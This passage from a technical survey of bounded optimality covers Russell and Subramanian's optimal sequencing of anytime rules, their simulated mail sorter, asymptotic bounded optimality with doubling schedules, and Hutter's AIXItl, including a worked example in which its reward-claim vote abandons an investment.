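where k = 0 stands for the empty sequence, with quality and value 0. If rule i finishes at time t after rule k, it raises the quality from q_k to q_i in all cases in which the deadline comes later than t. In the example, finishing r₁ at 2 seconds is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Finishing r₂ at 7 seconds adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. Finishing r₃ at 14 seconds adds 0.2 × 0 = 0. The designer fills in the table and reads the optimal value from the row for the best rule.

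By Theorem 3, this procedure finds an optimal sequence in O(n²L) time, that is, in at most a constant multiple of n²L steps, where L is the sum of all the run times. Forty rules with run times of 1, 2, …, 40 seconds have L = 820, so n²L is about 1.3 million. The dependence on L is a weakness because measuring the same run times in milliseconds makes L a thousand times larger, although writing the problem down takes only a few more digits per rule. Rounding the numbers gives a faster procedure that comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes.

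Some distributions allow an exact solution without a separate entry for each moment in time:

| Deadline distribution | Time to find an optimal sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | O(n²L) | Theorem 3 |
| Uniform over a period longer than L | O(n²) | Theorem 4 |
| Uniform over a shorter period | O(n³) | Theorem 5 |
| Exponential | O(n²) | Theorem 6 |

With a long uniform distribution, the probability that the deadline falls during a given rule doesn't depend on when the rule starts. With an exponential distribution, the chance of an interruption in the next second doesn't depend on how long the machine has been running. In both cases the best rule can come last, so the designer need only consider sequences that end with it. With a short uniform distribution, the formula works only for sequences that fit before the last possible deadline. Such a sequence may have to end with a different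 rule, so the designer has to check every possible last rule, which multiplies the work by n.

By 1995 nobody had proved the general problem intractable, and Russell and Subramanian leave the question open. They report John Binder's 1994 result that an algorithm needs exponentially many oracle calls in the worst case if it can learn about the deadline distribution only by asking for the value of P_d at one time per call. This lower bound is compatible with Theorem 3, because L can be exponential in the number of digits used to write down the run times. It also doesn't rule out the fast methods for uniform and exponential distributions, which use a known formula for P_d.

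Dean and Boddy consider a robot that must schedule its own deliberation while it operates, dividing the time among several predicted events. They treat the time this scheduling takes as negligible, which they justify by showing that the scheduling is simple. Russell and Subramanian don't need this approximation, because the sequence is already part of the program when the episode begins.

### The mail sorter

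Russell and Subramanian test the method on a simulated machine that reads handwritten or printed zip codes. A letter has utility 1 in the correct bin, 0 in the wrong bin, and a value in between in the reject bin. The quality of a network is therefore its probability of reading the zip code correctly. The arrival of the next letter is the deadline for the current one. If no network has finished by then, the machine rejects the letter using a rule with zero run time, so letters never jam.

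The designer can choose from 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds has accuracy 1 − e^(−0.9t). This rises steeply and then flattens out, from 59% at 1 second to 83% at 2 seconds, 93% at 3 seconds and 99.5% at 6 seconds. Beyond that, extra time buys almost nothing. The simulation compares four types of program, using Poisson distributions with various means for the time between letters:

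| Program | Networks it runs | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-optimal sequence | an optimised sequence | about 7% better than the best single network at 10 s between letters |
| Best single network | the one with the highest value | peaks at about the same arrival rate as the sequence |
| 50% rule | one whose run time is the average time between letters | matches the best single network for averages up to 2 s, far worse above 5 s |
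| 90% rule | one that finishes before the next letter 90% of the time | poor for averages up to 3 s, close to the best single network above 4 s |

Average utility per second, the measure used here, peaks at around six letters per minute for both the sequence and the best single network. The 50% rule does badly when letters arrive slowly because it uses the extra time to gain very little accuracy. When letters arrive every 10 seconds on average, it runs a 10-second network, which is less than half a percentage point more accurate than the 6-second one but fails to finish for about half the letters. The sequence does better at slow arrival rates mainly because it rejects fewer letters, since a short network has usually produced an answer before the next letter arrives.

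In a second experiment, the time between letters still averages 20 seconds, but its variance increases. The sequence performs about equally well throughout, and its lead over the best single network grows. This agrees with Dean and Boddy's argument about a robot that classifies objects on a conveyor belt. They expected procedures that give one answer after a fixed time to do well when the available time varies little, and procedures that improve gradually to do better when it varies a lot.

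Russell and Subramanian stress that the 7% gain requires no extra computational resources. This is true of processor time, but a sequence of networks needs more memory than one network, and the simulation has no penalty for memory use. The size of the gain also depends on the assumed accuracy curve and on an overall utility that combines sorting quality, rejection rate and speed with weights that the paper doesn't state. The simulation is good evidence that a sequence can beat a single network under plausible conditions, but the gain would probably be different for a real sorter.

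### When the deadline distribution is wrong

The optimal sequence is only as good as the designer's P_d. Later work on *contract algorithms* considers how to use a distribution without depending on it completely. These algorithms need to know their run time in advance and may return nothing useful if stopped early. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* shows how to sequence them optimally with or without a distribution for the deadline.

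*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) combines the two cases. Its schedule runs one contract algorithm repeatedly, each time for twice as long as before. Whenever the deadline comes, the machine has completed a run at least a quarter as long as the time that has passed, and no schedule can guarantee a larger fraction. The designer can still shift the whole schedule to suit a predicted distribution of deadlines. If the distribution is correct, the best shift makes the expected length of the longest completed run at least about 36% of the expected time available. The guarantee of a quarter holds even if the distribution is wrong.

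This protection takes time that a designer who knew the exact deadline could use for a single run, as in Theorem 1. That run would be useless, however, if the deadline came slightly earlier. The dynamic programme returns the sequence that is best if P_d is right, even if a small error in P_d would make that sequence much worse.

### Learning the rules

The results up to Theorem 6 also assume that the designer already has the rules and knows their qualities. Theorem 7 covers the case where an algorithm must learn both from training episodes. For each possible run time, the algorithm searches a finite set of candidate rules and returns one, which is enough because a sequence never needs two rules with the same run time.

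The theorem requires two kinds of accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, each learned rule has a quality within ε of the best candidate with the same run time. With probability at least 1 − δ_q, the estimate of its quality is within ε_q of the truth. The designer then applies the sequencing method to the learned rules, using the estimates. According to the theorem, the resulting program p satisfies

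V(p_opt, M, **E**) − V(p, M, **E**) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in p_opt.

The proof starts with p_opt and replaces each of its rules with the learned rule that has the same run time. This lowers the value by at most ε, because the value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules. The new sequence's estimated value is at most ε_q below its true value. The sequencing method returns a program whose estimated value is at least as high, and that program's true value is at most ε_q below its estimate. The total loss is therefore at most ε + 2ε_q, which is 0.04 if ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01.

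The stated probability appears slightly too high. The last step needs accurate estimates for the rules in the program that the method returns, and these may differ from the rules that replaced those of p_opt. Requiring accurate estimates for all n learned rules fixes this and gives a probability of at least 1 − mδ − nδ_q. With 40 rules, five of them in p_opt, and δ = δ_q = 0.001, the probability falls from 99% to 95.5%. The bound on the loss doesn't change.

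Theorem 7 assumes the run times and the deadline distribution are known, though Russell and Subramanian expect that similar bounds would hold if the designer had to estimate them too. It compares p only with the best program made from the candidate rules, so p can be poor if all the candidates are poor. It also requires the training episodes to come from the same distribution as the later ones, which Russell and Subramanian consider too restrictive for an agent whose learning affects what it encounters next. The learning happens outside the agent, before the program is installed, and the time spent on it does not affect V.

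## Asymptotic bounded optimality as equality on a faster machine

Even a small upgrade to the processor can change which program is bounded-optimal. The earlier example had three rules, r₁ (quality 0.2, 2 seconds), r₂ (0.5, 5 seconds) and r₃ (0.7, 7 seconds). With a deadline at 6 seconds, the best program is r₂, but on a processor 20% faster, r₃ finishes in about 5.8 seconds and becomes the best program.

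Russell and Subramanian take a less brittle standard from complexity theory, the study of how running time grows with the size of a problem. Theorists count it as progress when a sorting algorithm's running time grows like n log n instead of n², but not when a programmer replaces "multiply by 2" with a slightly faster bit shift. Because they ignore constant factors, their results hold on many machines, and they can use one algorithm inside another without repeating the analysis. *Asymptotic bounded optimality* (ABO) makes the same allowance for constant factors when judging agents.

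### The definitions

Let T_a(n) be the longest time that algorithm a takes on any input of size n. Definition 11 calls a *classically optimal* for a problem if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival algorithm a′ that solves the problem and every n > n₀,

T_a(n) ≤ k T_a′(n)

Merge sort meets this definition among algorithms that sort by comparing items. Insertion sort doesn't, because its running time grows like n². At a million items it takes roughly 50,000 times as many steps as merge sort, and the ratio eventually exceeds any k.

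For agents, the designer needs a measure n(E) of how complex an environment is, and a class **E** that contains environments of unlimited complexity. Let V\*(p, M, n, **E**) be the lowest value that program p obtains on machine M in any environment of complexity n. By Definition 13, p is *worst-case ABO* on M if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival p′ and every n > n₀,

V\*(p, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(p′, M, n, **E**)

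Here kM is M made k times faster. Another version of the definition gives the machine k times as much memory instead. Russell and Subramanian describe such a program as "basically along the right lines", since it needs only a better machine to match any other program.

The same k and n₀ have to work against all rivals. With unlimited rivals, there might be no such k and n₀, because for any n₀ some rival might store the answers to every input of one size above n₀ and look them up. The finite language L_M limits the tables that programs on M can hold.

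Definition 14 gives an average-case version for designers who have a probability distribution over environments. Program p is *average-case ABO* if there is a k such that, for every rival p′,

V(p, kM, **E**) ≥ V(p′, M, **E**)

This version has no n₀ and no measure of complexity. It can differ greatly from strict bounded optimality, as in the goalkeeper example. On M, the calculating program dives too late and has a value of 0. On a machine 1.5 times as fast, it completes its six instructions in time and saves every shot. No program on M can do that, so the calculating program is ABO with k = 1.5.

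### Why the machine changes and not the time limit

In complexity theory it makes no difference whether an algorithm gets a machine k times faster or k times longer to run. Russell and Subramanian explain in a footnote that only the faster machine makes sense for agents. Their programs control their own running time and trade it against the quality of the answer, so a designer can't just let a program "run k times longer". Running longer would also lower the agent's score if delay is penalized. Slowing the whole environment down by a factor of k would have the same effect as a faster machine, but they consider this less realistic. For a goalkeeper, it would mean slowing down the ball, which the designer can't do.

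Classical optimality is a special case of worst-case ABO. In a *classical task environment* (Definition 12), the agent receives a problem as its first percept. A correct answer after running time T has utility u(T), which is positive and decreases with T, and a program that gives no correct answer gets 0. A program is classically optimal for a problem if and only if it is worst-case ABO in the corresponding class of environments (Theorem 8).

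The proof is short. Since u decreases, a correct program's lowest value at size n comes from its slowest run, and is u(T_p(n)) on M. On kM the same run takes T_p(n)/k. The ABO condition therefore becomes

u(T_p(n)/k) ≥ u(T_p′(n))

which holds exactly when T_p(n) ≤ k T_p′(n), the condition in Definition 11. Rivals that sometimes answer wrongly have a lowest value of 0 and are no threat. The theorem shows that ABO extends an established idea, but it covers only environments in which a late answer is still worth something.

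### One program for every deadline

The dynamic programme for sequencing rules needs the deadline distribution. Because ABO allows a program a faster machine, Russell and Subramanian can construct a single program that doesn't need it. Under Definition 15, a program is *universally ABO* for a family of value functions if it is ABO for every function in the family. The functions may penalise delay differently, but they must all rank the available actions in the same order at all times. One family can include fixed deadlines, uncertain deadlines and time costs. The definition excludes a car that should brake if it acts early but swerve if it acts late, because the better action changes with time.

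The construction comes from work by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein in 1991:

1. Choose a time ε shorter than the running time of any program that does something.
2. For each of the deadlines ε, 2ε, 4ε, 8ε and so on, find a program that is ABO for that fixed deadline. Call these programs p₀, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.
3. Run them one after another, with a test after each to decide whether to stop.

With the three rules, ε can be 1 second. No rule finishes within 1 second, so p₀ does nothing. The best program is r₁ for deadlines at 2 and 4 seconds, because r₂ takes 5 seconds. For a deadline at 8 seconds and all later deadlines, the best program is r₃. The universal program therefore does nothing at first, then runs r₁ twice, then runs r₃ repeatedly for as long as it continues.

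On M, the first run of r₁ finishes at 2 seconds, the second at 4, and r₃ at 11. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, r₃ never finishes in time, and the program's expected quality is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. On 4M, r₁ first finishes at 0.5 seconds and r₃ at 2.75. The program then has quality 0.2 for 2.25 seconds and 0.7 for the remaining 7.25, so its expected quality is (0.45 + 5.075)/10 = 0.5525.

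| Machine | r₁ first finishes (s) | r₃ first finishes (s) | Value of the universal program | Value of the best program on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 2M | 1 | 5.5 | 0.405 | 0.455 |
| 4M | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.5525 | 0.5775 |

Russell and Subramanian compare the universal program on 4M, which has value 0.5525, with the best program on M, which has value 0.25. Much of this difference comes from the faster processor. Running r₂ alone on 4M instead of M would raise its value from 0.25 to about 0.44. The last column is a fairer test of the program. The universal program gets 64% of the best available value on M and 96% on 4M. The remaining loss on the two faster machines comes entirely from running r₁ twice. Without the repetition, the program would be r₁r₃, which is one of the best programs on both machines.

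The universal program needs much less than four times the speed in this example. For any k of at least 1.1, its value is 0.7 − 0.59/k, which reaches 0.25 when k is about 1.31. It needs k = 2.2 to match the best program on M at every possible deadline, rather than on average. The hardest case is a deadline at 5 seconds, when M can just finish r₂. The universal program never runs r₂, so it must have finished r₃ by then, and with k = 2.2 it finishes r₃ at 11/2.2 = 5 seconds.

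### Where the factor 4 comes from

Consider a rival on M with a deadline at time t, and suppose that t lies between 2^j ε and 2^(j+1) ε. The universal program contains p_(j+1), a program chosen for the later deadline 2^(j+1) ε. Since p_(j+1) may use at least as much time as the rival, its answer is at least as good. The universal program also has to run everything that comes before it. The total time on M is at most

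ε(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(j+1)) < 2^(j+2) ε ≤ 4t

On 4M, all of this finishes before t. The universal program therefore has an answer at least as good as the rival's at every moment, so it does at least as well under any deadline distribution.

Some deadlines need almost the full factor. Suppose ε is 1 second and the best rule for a deadline just after 1,024 seconds takes slightly longer than 1,024 seconds. The program for the 1,024-second deadline can't include this rule. The universal program may not match the rule until it runs the next program, which takes up to 2,048 seconds. By the end of that run, it may have used a total of 4,095 seconds on M.

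Doubling is the best choice of growth rate. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) states that if each run is b times as long as the one before, the required speed-up is at most b²/(b − 1). This has its minimum of 4 at b = 2 and rises to 4.5 at b = 1.5 and b = 3. With slower growth the machine spends too much time on short runs, and with faster growth the deadline is more likely to fall in the middle of a very long one. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) cites a later proof that no other schedule needs a smaller speed-up. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules reach 4. These results assume that each run starts from scratch, so a program that could reuse its earlier work might need a smaller speed-up.

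*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes the ratio as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruption. On this reading, the factor is 4 because the designer doesn't know the deadline, and learning something about the deadline can reduce it. If a prediction gives one exact time, the designer can shift the doubling schedule so that a run ends then. That run takes up half the elapsed time, because all the earlier runs together take up the other half, and the factor falls to 2. But if the deadline comes just before the predicted time, the longest completed run is the previous one, which lasted only a quarter of the elapsed time. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error can bring the factor back almost to 4 in every schedule that achieves 2 when the prediction is correct and guarantees 4 otherwise.

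The derivation so far assumes that each component is the best program for its deadline. If each p_j is only ABO for its deadline, with constant k_j, Lemma 6 requires a machine 4 max k_j times as fast, and the result holds only above the largest n_j. Two programs that need 3M and 5M would together require 20M. The lemma also assumes that the constants have a largest value. They might not, because the construction allows infinitely many deadlines and the constants could keep growing. The assumption holds for the three rules, since every component is exactly optimal and has k_j = 1.

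### When to stop

The universal program gets better answers over time, but it also needs a rule for when to act on one. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can stop when the signal arrives. By Theorem 10, it is then universally ABO for uncertain deadlines, even with no other information about when the deadline is likely to fall.

With a time cost there is no signal, and a program that kept looking for better answers would keep adding to its time cost indefinitely. Theorem 9 covers this case by giving the program an *aspiration level*, the quality of the answer that an ABO program designed for that particular time cost would act on. The universal program stops as soon as a component reaches this level. On a sufficiently fast machine, this happens no later than the specialised program reaches it on M, so the universal program gets at least as good an answer at no greater time cost.

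If each second reduces a program's value by 0.05, the best program on M is r₃, so the aspiration level is 0.7. On 4M the universal program reaches this quality after 2.75 seconds, so its value is 0.7 − 0.1375, or about 0.56, compared with 0.35 for r₃ on M.

The aspiration level makes the program less universal, because to set it the designer has to know how good an answer the specialised program would give. Finding that out requires much of the analysis that the universal program was supposed to avoid. The level is also based on what is worthwhile on M, even though the universal program runs on the faster machine 4M. If each second of running time lowers the score by 0.12, no rule scores above 0 on M, and the best choice there is to do nothing. The aspiration level is then 0, so the universal program also stops immediately and scores 0. Running r₃ alone on 4M would have scored 0.49. Theorem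 9 still holds, because the universal program only has to match the best result on M.

Russell and Subramanian also built universal programs for their simulated mail sorter. They used networks whose accuracy rises more slowly than in their main simulation, reaching about 86% after 10 seconds. On a machine four times faster, the universal program had higher throughput and accuracy than the bounded-optimal sequence on the original machine for every average arrival time they tested. This confirms the theory, but a comparison on the same machine would have been more useful for choosing which program to install.

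They use universal programs mainly as parts of larger systems. Suppose a robot has one program to interpret images and another to plan. The designer of each part usually doesn't know how much time it will get. If both parts are universal, the designer of the whole system can decide later how to divide the available time between them, then apply the doubling construction again to the combination. Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 how to compute this division in a number of steps proportional to the size of the system, provided the parts form a tree in which each has a limited number of branches. Needing a machine 4 times as fast may be reasonable for this, though the factor of 4 can apply again at each level where a designer uses the construction.

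### How much the constants hide

Definitions 13 and 14 allow any finite k. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an ABO program "unless k were enormous", but no definition includes this condition. Without it, ABO includes programs that bounded optimality was supposed to exclude. For example, the exhaustive chess program would lose every real game on time, but it is average-case ABO with k around 10^50 if perfect play scores at least as well against grandmasters as any program on the PC.

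The three-rule example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Under the uniform deadline, on a fast enough machine, any sequence that contains r₂ or r₃ beats the best program on M, because its value approaches at least 0.5 as k grows. All of these sequences therefore satisfy Definition 14, regardless of order or repetition. A sequence containing only r₁ does not, because its value can never exceed 0.2. ABO can rule out a program whose answers would be too poor even without time pressure, but it gives little help in choosing among the rest.

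Ignoring a constant factor is also riskier when there are deadlines than in classical complexity theory. A sorting program that is three times too slow still produces the correct output, but a goalkeeper that is 1.5 times too slow misses every shot.

Another difficulty is that worst-case ABO places no condition on a program's performance when n is at most n₀. Suppose an agent has one minute to say whether a string of n bits contains an even number of ones, and M can read at most a billion bits in that time. For any longer string, every program on M leaves some bit unread. Flipping that bit changes the right answer but not the program's answer, so every program has a worst-case value of 0. Any program then satisfies Definition 13 with k = 1 and n₀ equal to a billion, including one that always answers "even" and gets some five-bit strings wrong. The definition is more informative when the available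 time grows with n, or when late answers keep some value.

Jürgen Schmidhuber makes a related complaint about asymptotic results in *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history and prospects. He discusses a general search algorithm that is as fast as the unknown fastest solver for a class of problems, apart from a factor of at most 1 + ε and an additive constant that doesn't depend on the instance. The constant "may be huge", he writes, and practical applications may not be able to ignore it. Raising n₀ can hide such a constant completely, because the constant matters less as running times grow.

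The measure of complexity also needs justification. The number of cities is a natural measure for a route-planning problem, but a household robot's environment has no obvious size. The choice affects the result because V\* takes the worst case among environments of equal complexity, and a different measure groups them differently. This part of the definition makes no difference in the rule-based examples, where the quality of an answer depends only on running time, so worst-case and average-case performance are the same.

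### Comparisons that state the speed

Scheduling researchers make a similar comparison, called *resource augmentation*, in which they give an algorithm more resources than the ideal solution they measure it against. *On Packet Scheduling with Adversarial Jamming and Speedup* (2017) traces the idea to Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan's work on computer memory, and credits Bala Kalyanasundaram and Kirk Pruhs with popularising it in scheduling. It also reports a result close in form to ABO: a version of the rule "do the job with the earliest deadline first" that can turn jobs away matches the ideal schedule if it runs on a machine twice as fast.

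In this literature the size of the speed-up is part of the result. *A Little Clairvoyance Is All You Need* (2025) describes an algorithm, studied by Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs, that always works on whichever job has received the least processing so far. On a machine 1 + ε times as fast, the total time that jobs spend in the system is at most 1 + 1/ε times the optimum on the original machine. This factor is 2 for a machine twice as fast and 11 for one only 10% faster, so a designer can see how much each increase in speed improves the guarantee. Lemma 6 gives similar information for the universal program, but Definitions 13 and 14 require only that some k exist.

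Two later works, *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) and *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), present bounded optimality in its strict form. The second contrasts it with a theory of how an agent can learn to make such decisions itself.

A guarantee with a stated speed-up can also show how a program compares with others on the same machine. Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, notes that such guarantees imply near-optimal performance at most levels of resources. The argument carries over to ABO if a program has the same constant k whatever the speed of the original machine, as the universal program does in the rule model. Suppose k = 4, utility lies between 0 and 1, and the machines are M, 4M, 16M and so on. On each machine after the first, the program does at least as well as the best program on the previous machine.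 It can therefore fall more than 0.1 short of the best only where the best value has risen by more than 0.1 since the previous machine. This can happen at most nine times, because the total rise can't exceed 1. On every other machine after the first, the program is within 0.1 of bounded-optimal. The same reasoning is valid for k = 10^50, but it has no practical use because nobody will ever have two machines that differ so much in speed.

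## AIXItl as a choice among all short, fast programs in every cycle

Russell and Subramanian could construct best programs only for machines that run a fixed list of rules. Hutter wanted one construction for every task in every computable environment, and he accepted that it would need an enormous computing time. He assumes that some program of reasonable length behaves intelligently while using a reasonable time per cycle, and he considers this assumption the basis of all AI research. Nobody knows what this program is, but suppose it has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per cycle. Hutter looks for a computable agent at least as intelligent as every program within those limits.

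Ideally, this agent would also need only t steps per cycle. Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, so he settles for c·t steps, where c is a constant. He plans to run every program of up to l bits in each cycle and use the best output. There are about 2^l such programs, so c is about 2^l. The hard part is recognising the best output.

### The first attempt: a mixture of fast environments

Hutter first tries limiting the environments that the agent considers. In place of AIXI's incomputable mixture ξ, he takes a time-limited one, which keeps only the environments ρ that have a description of at most l bits and take at most t steps to compute:

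ξ^tl = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) ρ, summed over every ρ of length at most l and time at most t

The agent then plans exactly as AIXI does, with ξ^tl in place of ξ. If each cycle has N possible combinations of action and percept, and the agent looks h cycles ahead, it considers N^h sequences of actions and percepts. For each sequence it consults about 2^l environments, so a decision takes roughly N^h · 2^l · t steps. An agent that already knew the true environment and planned in the same exhaustive way would take about N^h · t steps, so Hutter's universal agent takes about 2^l times as long.

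He rejects this result because the specialised agents in the comparison are all exhaustive planners. In chess, with 30 legal moves in each position, an exhaustive player that can examine a billion positions per move can search only six half-moves ahead, which lead to about 730 million (30^6) positions. Hutter calls such a program "a very poor player". The comparison leaves out better chess programs, which ignore most lines of play and reuse work from earlier moves.

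The time-limited mixture works better for predicting a sequence of bits than for choosing actions, because a predictor doesn't need to plan and has little left to do once it has the probability of the next bit. Most of the skill of an agent that acts may lie in how it avoids searching every possibility, and putting a time limit on the environments doesn't help find ways to do that.

### Programs that rate their own actions

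Hutter's second attempt limits the agent programs instead. A program of up to l bits may use any method to choose its action, as long as it outputs the action within t steps. AIXItl runs all these programs in every cycle and takes the action chosen by one of them.

Ideally, AIXItl would follow the program with the highest expected future reward. Let h be the history of actions and percepts so far, and let V_ξ(p, h) be the total reward that program p would earn from now until the end of the agent's life if p chose every remaining action, averaged over environments according to ξ. But V_ξ is incomputable, and approximating it by brute force is as slow as AIXI's own planning.

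Hutter has each program estimate its own reward. With every action, the program must output this estimate as a number w, its *claimed reward*, and the time it spends computing w counts towards t. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest w.

A program that claimed a billion in every cycle would always win this vote, so Hutter admits only programs that never overrate themselves. He calls such a program a *valid approximation*, and defines the predicate VA(p) as

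VA(p): w(p, h) ≤ V_ξ(p, h) in every cycle and for every possible history h

This must hold even for histories in which other programs chose the earlier actions. AIXItl can follow a different program in each cycle, so a program may have to take over in a situation its own actions would never have led to. Each program's input therefore includes the actions AIXItl actually took.

Under this condition, a program may claim less than it would earn, but not more. If rewards are never negative, a program that always claims 0 is valid whatever it does.

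A fast program can put a lower limit on V_ξ, which no program can compute, because V_ξ is a sum of terms that are never negative, one for each environment that fits the history. The program can add up its weighted rewards in a few of these environments and leave out the rest, and the result is never too high. This requires V_ξ to be a plain weighted sum, so Hutter does not divide it by the total weight of the environments that still fit. The divisor would be the same for every program in a given cycle, so omitting it doesn't change which program AIXItl chooses.

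With more time, a program can include more environments in its estimate, and its claim can come as close as desired to the best achievable value. Sometimes it can avoid running a slow environment program by proving that a faster one is equivalent and using that one instead. Hutter gives the example of the digits of π, which a short program may compute slowly and a longer one quickly.

AIXItl admits a program only if VA(p) can be proved in a fixed formal system. This proof can be easy. For example, if a program checks its own claim in every cycle and replaces it with 0 whenever the check fails, proving that the program is valid only requires showing that the check works.

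### The nine steps

The designer chooses l, t and a third limit, l_P, which is the length in bits of the proofs to be considered. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and read each one as a proof. Whenever a string proves VA(p) for some program p, keep p.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that any program that takes more than t steps in a cycle stops, claims 0 and outputs an arbitrary action.
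4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run all the modified programs on the history so far. Each one continues from where it stopped in the previous cycle, so it can reuse earlier work.
6. Select the program with the highest claim.
7. Take the action that this program recommends.
8. Receive the next percept from the environment.
9. Start the next cycle and return to step 5.

The first three steps happen once, before the agent acts, and produce a fixed pool of programs. The remaining steps repeat in every cycle for as long as the agent runs, and the environment does not proceed until step 7.

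Decryption shows how the vote can find a good action. Suppose the environment presents a message encrypted with RSA and rewards the agent for decrypting it. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of a large public number n can decrypt the message. For each candidate factor f, a large enough pool can contain a program with f written into its code. The program divides n by f. If there is a remainder, it claims a reward of 0. Otherwise, it decrypts the message and claims whatever reward it can establish. Almost all these programs claim 0, and AIXItl follows one that has a correct factor.

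AIXItl searches for the factors by running the whole pool of programs, although no single program in this example searches for them. If n has 1,024 bits, its factors typically have about 512 bits each, so the pool must contain roughly 2^512 programs, or 10^154. Hutter also discusses RSA and concludes that AIXItl could find the factors in theory, but that no practical amount of set-up time would be enough.

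### What Theorem 14 proves, and what it costs

Hutter compares programs by their claims. He calls p *effectively more or equally intelligent* than p′ if

w(p, h) ≥ w(p′, h) in every cycle and for every history h

Two programs may be incomparable, because each may claim more than the other in some histories. This order substitutes for an earlier one in the same paper, which ranks programs by V_ξ, the reward they can actually expect. AIXI comes first in the earlier order, but V_ξ is incomputable.

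Theorem 14 covers every program p that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA(p) no longer than l_P. It states that AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than any such p. It also gives the costs, up to constant factors:

| Quantity | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | log(l · t · l_P) |
| Set-up time, once | l_P² · 2^l_P |
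| Computing time per cycle | 2^l · t |

AIXItl's own program is short because it consists of a fixed routine and three numbers. The set-up time comes from checking 2^l_P strings, each of which takes about l_P² steps. Hutter's original paper has l_P instead of l_P², but the square already appears in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000), a shorter version from the end of the same year.

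Even with limits as small as l = 20 and t = 1,000, a cycle takes about a billion steps, which is manageable. But with l_P = 200, the set-up takes about 6 × 10^64 steps, and 200 bits are only enough for 25 characters of text. A useful l_P would have to be much larger. A proof of VA(p) has to specify p, so it is normally much longer than p. Hutter therefore expects the set-up to take longer than all the later cycles together in any reasonable lifetime.

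The ranking is easy to prove because step 6 selects the highest claim in the pool.

Theorem 14 compares only the programs' claims, so it doesn't show that AIXItl earns at least as much reward as any program in its pool. Hutter's informal summaries sound stronger, such as when he writes that, roughly speaking, if a computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, AIXItl is such a solution. The shorter version from 2000 describes the result more accurately when it says that the algorithm "has always higher rating" than any admitted program.

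Hutter treats high claims as a sign of intelligence because a valid program must be able to justify them. This is a good reason when comparing two valid programs, but AIXItl's own claim is the highest in the pool, and the program that made it may not choose the action in the next cycle. The theorem does not show that AIXItl itself is a valid approximation, and a small example shows that it may not be.

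### An investment that the vote abandons

Suppose an agent lives for two cycles. Idling gives a reward of 1 in either cycle, and investing gives 0. Collecting gives 10 in the second cycle if the agent invested in the first, and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, let ξ give all its weight to this environment, and let the pool contain only two programs, A and B.

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
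| A alone | invests, claims 10 | collects, claims 0 | 10 |
| B alone | idles, claims 1 | idles, claims 1 | 2 |
| AIXItl | follows A and invests | follows B and idles | 1 |

Every claim is valid. A will earn 10 if it stays in control, so it may claim 10 at first. A's second claim and B's first are too low, which the definition allows, and B's second is exact. Yet AIXItl earns less than either program would earn alone.

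Theorem 14 still holds, because AIXItl's claims of 10 and then 1 are at least as high as A's (10, then 0) and B's (1, then 1). But AIXItl claims 10 in the first cycle and earns a total of 1, so it overrates itself, which would exclude it from its own pool.

V_ξ(p, h) is calculated as if p will choose every remaining action, but winning the vote gives p control for only one cycle. A's claim of 10 depends on A also winning the second vote, but A claims too little in that vote and loses.

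A stronger condition on the programs solves this. In every history, a program's claim must be no higher than

expected next reward + expected claim of the same program in the next cycle

where the claim after the final cycle counts as 0. A breaks this rule, because it claims 10 when its next reward and next claim are both 0. If A claimed 10 again in the second cycle, it would satisfy the rule, and AIXItl would collect the 10.

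If every program in the pool satisfies the condition, then AIXItl's expected reward from any point onwards is at least the highest claim at that point, so AIXItl is itself a valid approximation. The proof works backwards from the end of a fixed lifetime. In the last cycle, the winning program's claim is no higher than its expected reward, which AIXItl receives. For an earlier cycle, suppose the result holds for the next one. AIXItl receives the winning program's next reward, and its expected reward from the following cycle onwards is at least the highest claim made then, which is at least the same program's new claim. AIXItl's expected total is therefore at least the winning program's next reward plus its next claim. By the condition, this sum is at least the program's current claim, which is the highest in the current cycle.

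Hutter's predicate VA(p) doesn't include this condition. Even if it did, the guarantee would cover only the programs' claimed values. If A's claimed value were 0 in both cycles, A would satisfy the condition, but AIXItl would follow B and earn 2, whereas A alone would earn 10.

A larger pool may also solve the problem without any new condition. Suppose the pool contains a third program that acts like A but claims 10 in both cycles. This program wins the second vote, and AIXItl gets the 10 even though A and B are still in the pool. The third program needs only slightly more code than A, so it would probably fit within generous limits on length, time and proofs.

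More generally, suppose the highest claim in every history is within ε of the best expected reward that any agent could still achieve. The winning program is valid, so its action begins a course of action worth at least its claim. Taking that action therefore loses at most ε in each cycle, and AIXItl loses at most mε over m cycles. In the example, the highest claim is correct in the first cycle. In the second cycle it is 1 although 10 is available, and AIXItl loses the difference of 9.

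In the shorter version from 2000, Hutter states without proof that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as l and t grow. In the 2003 exposition, he more cautiously expects convergence "in some sense" as l, t and l_P all grow. Even if AIXItl does converge in the limit, a designer would still not know how large these three limits must be in a particular environment before it stops abandoning its investments.

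### Hutter's reservations

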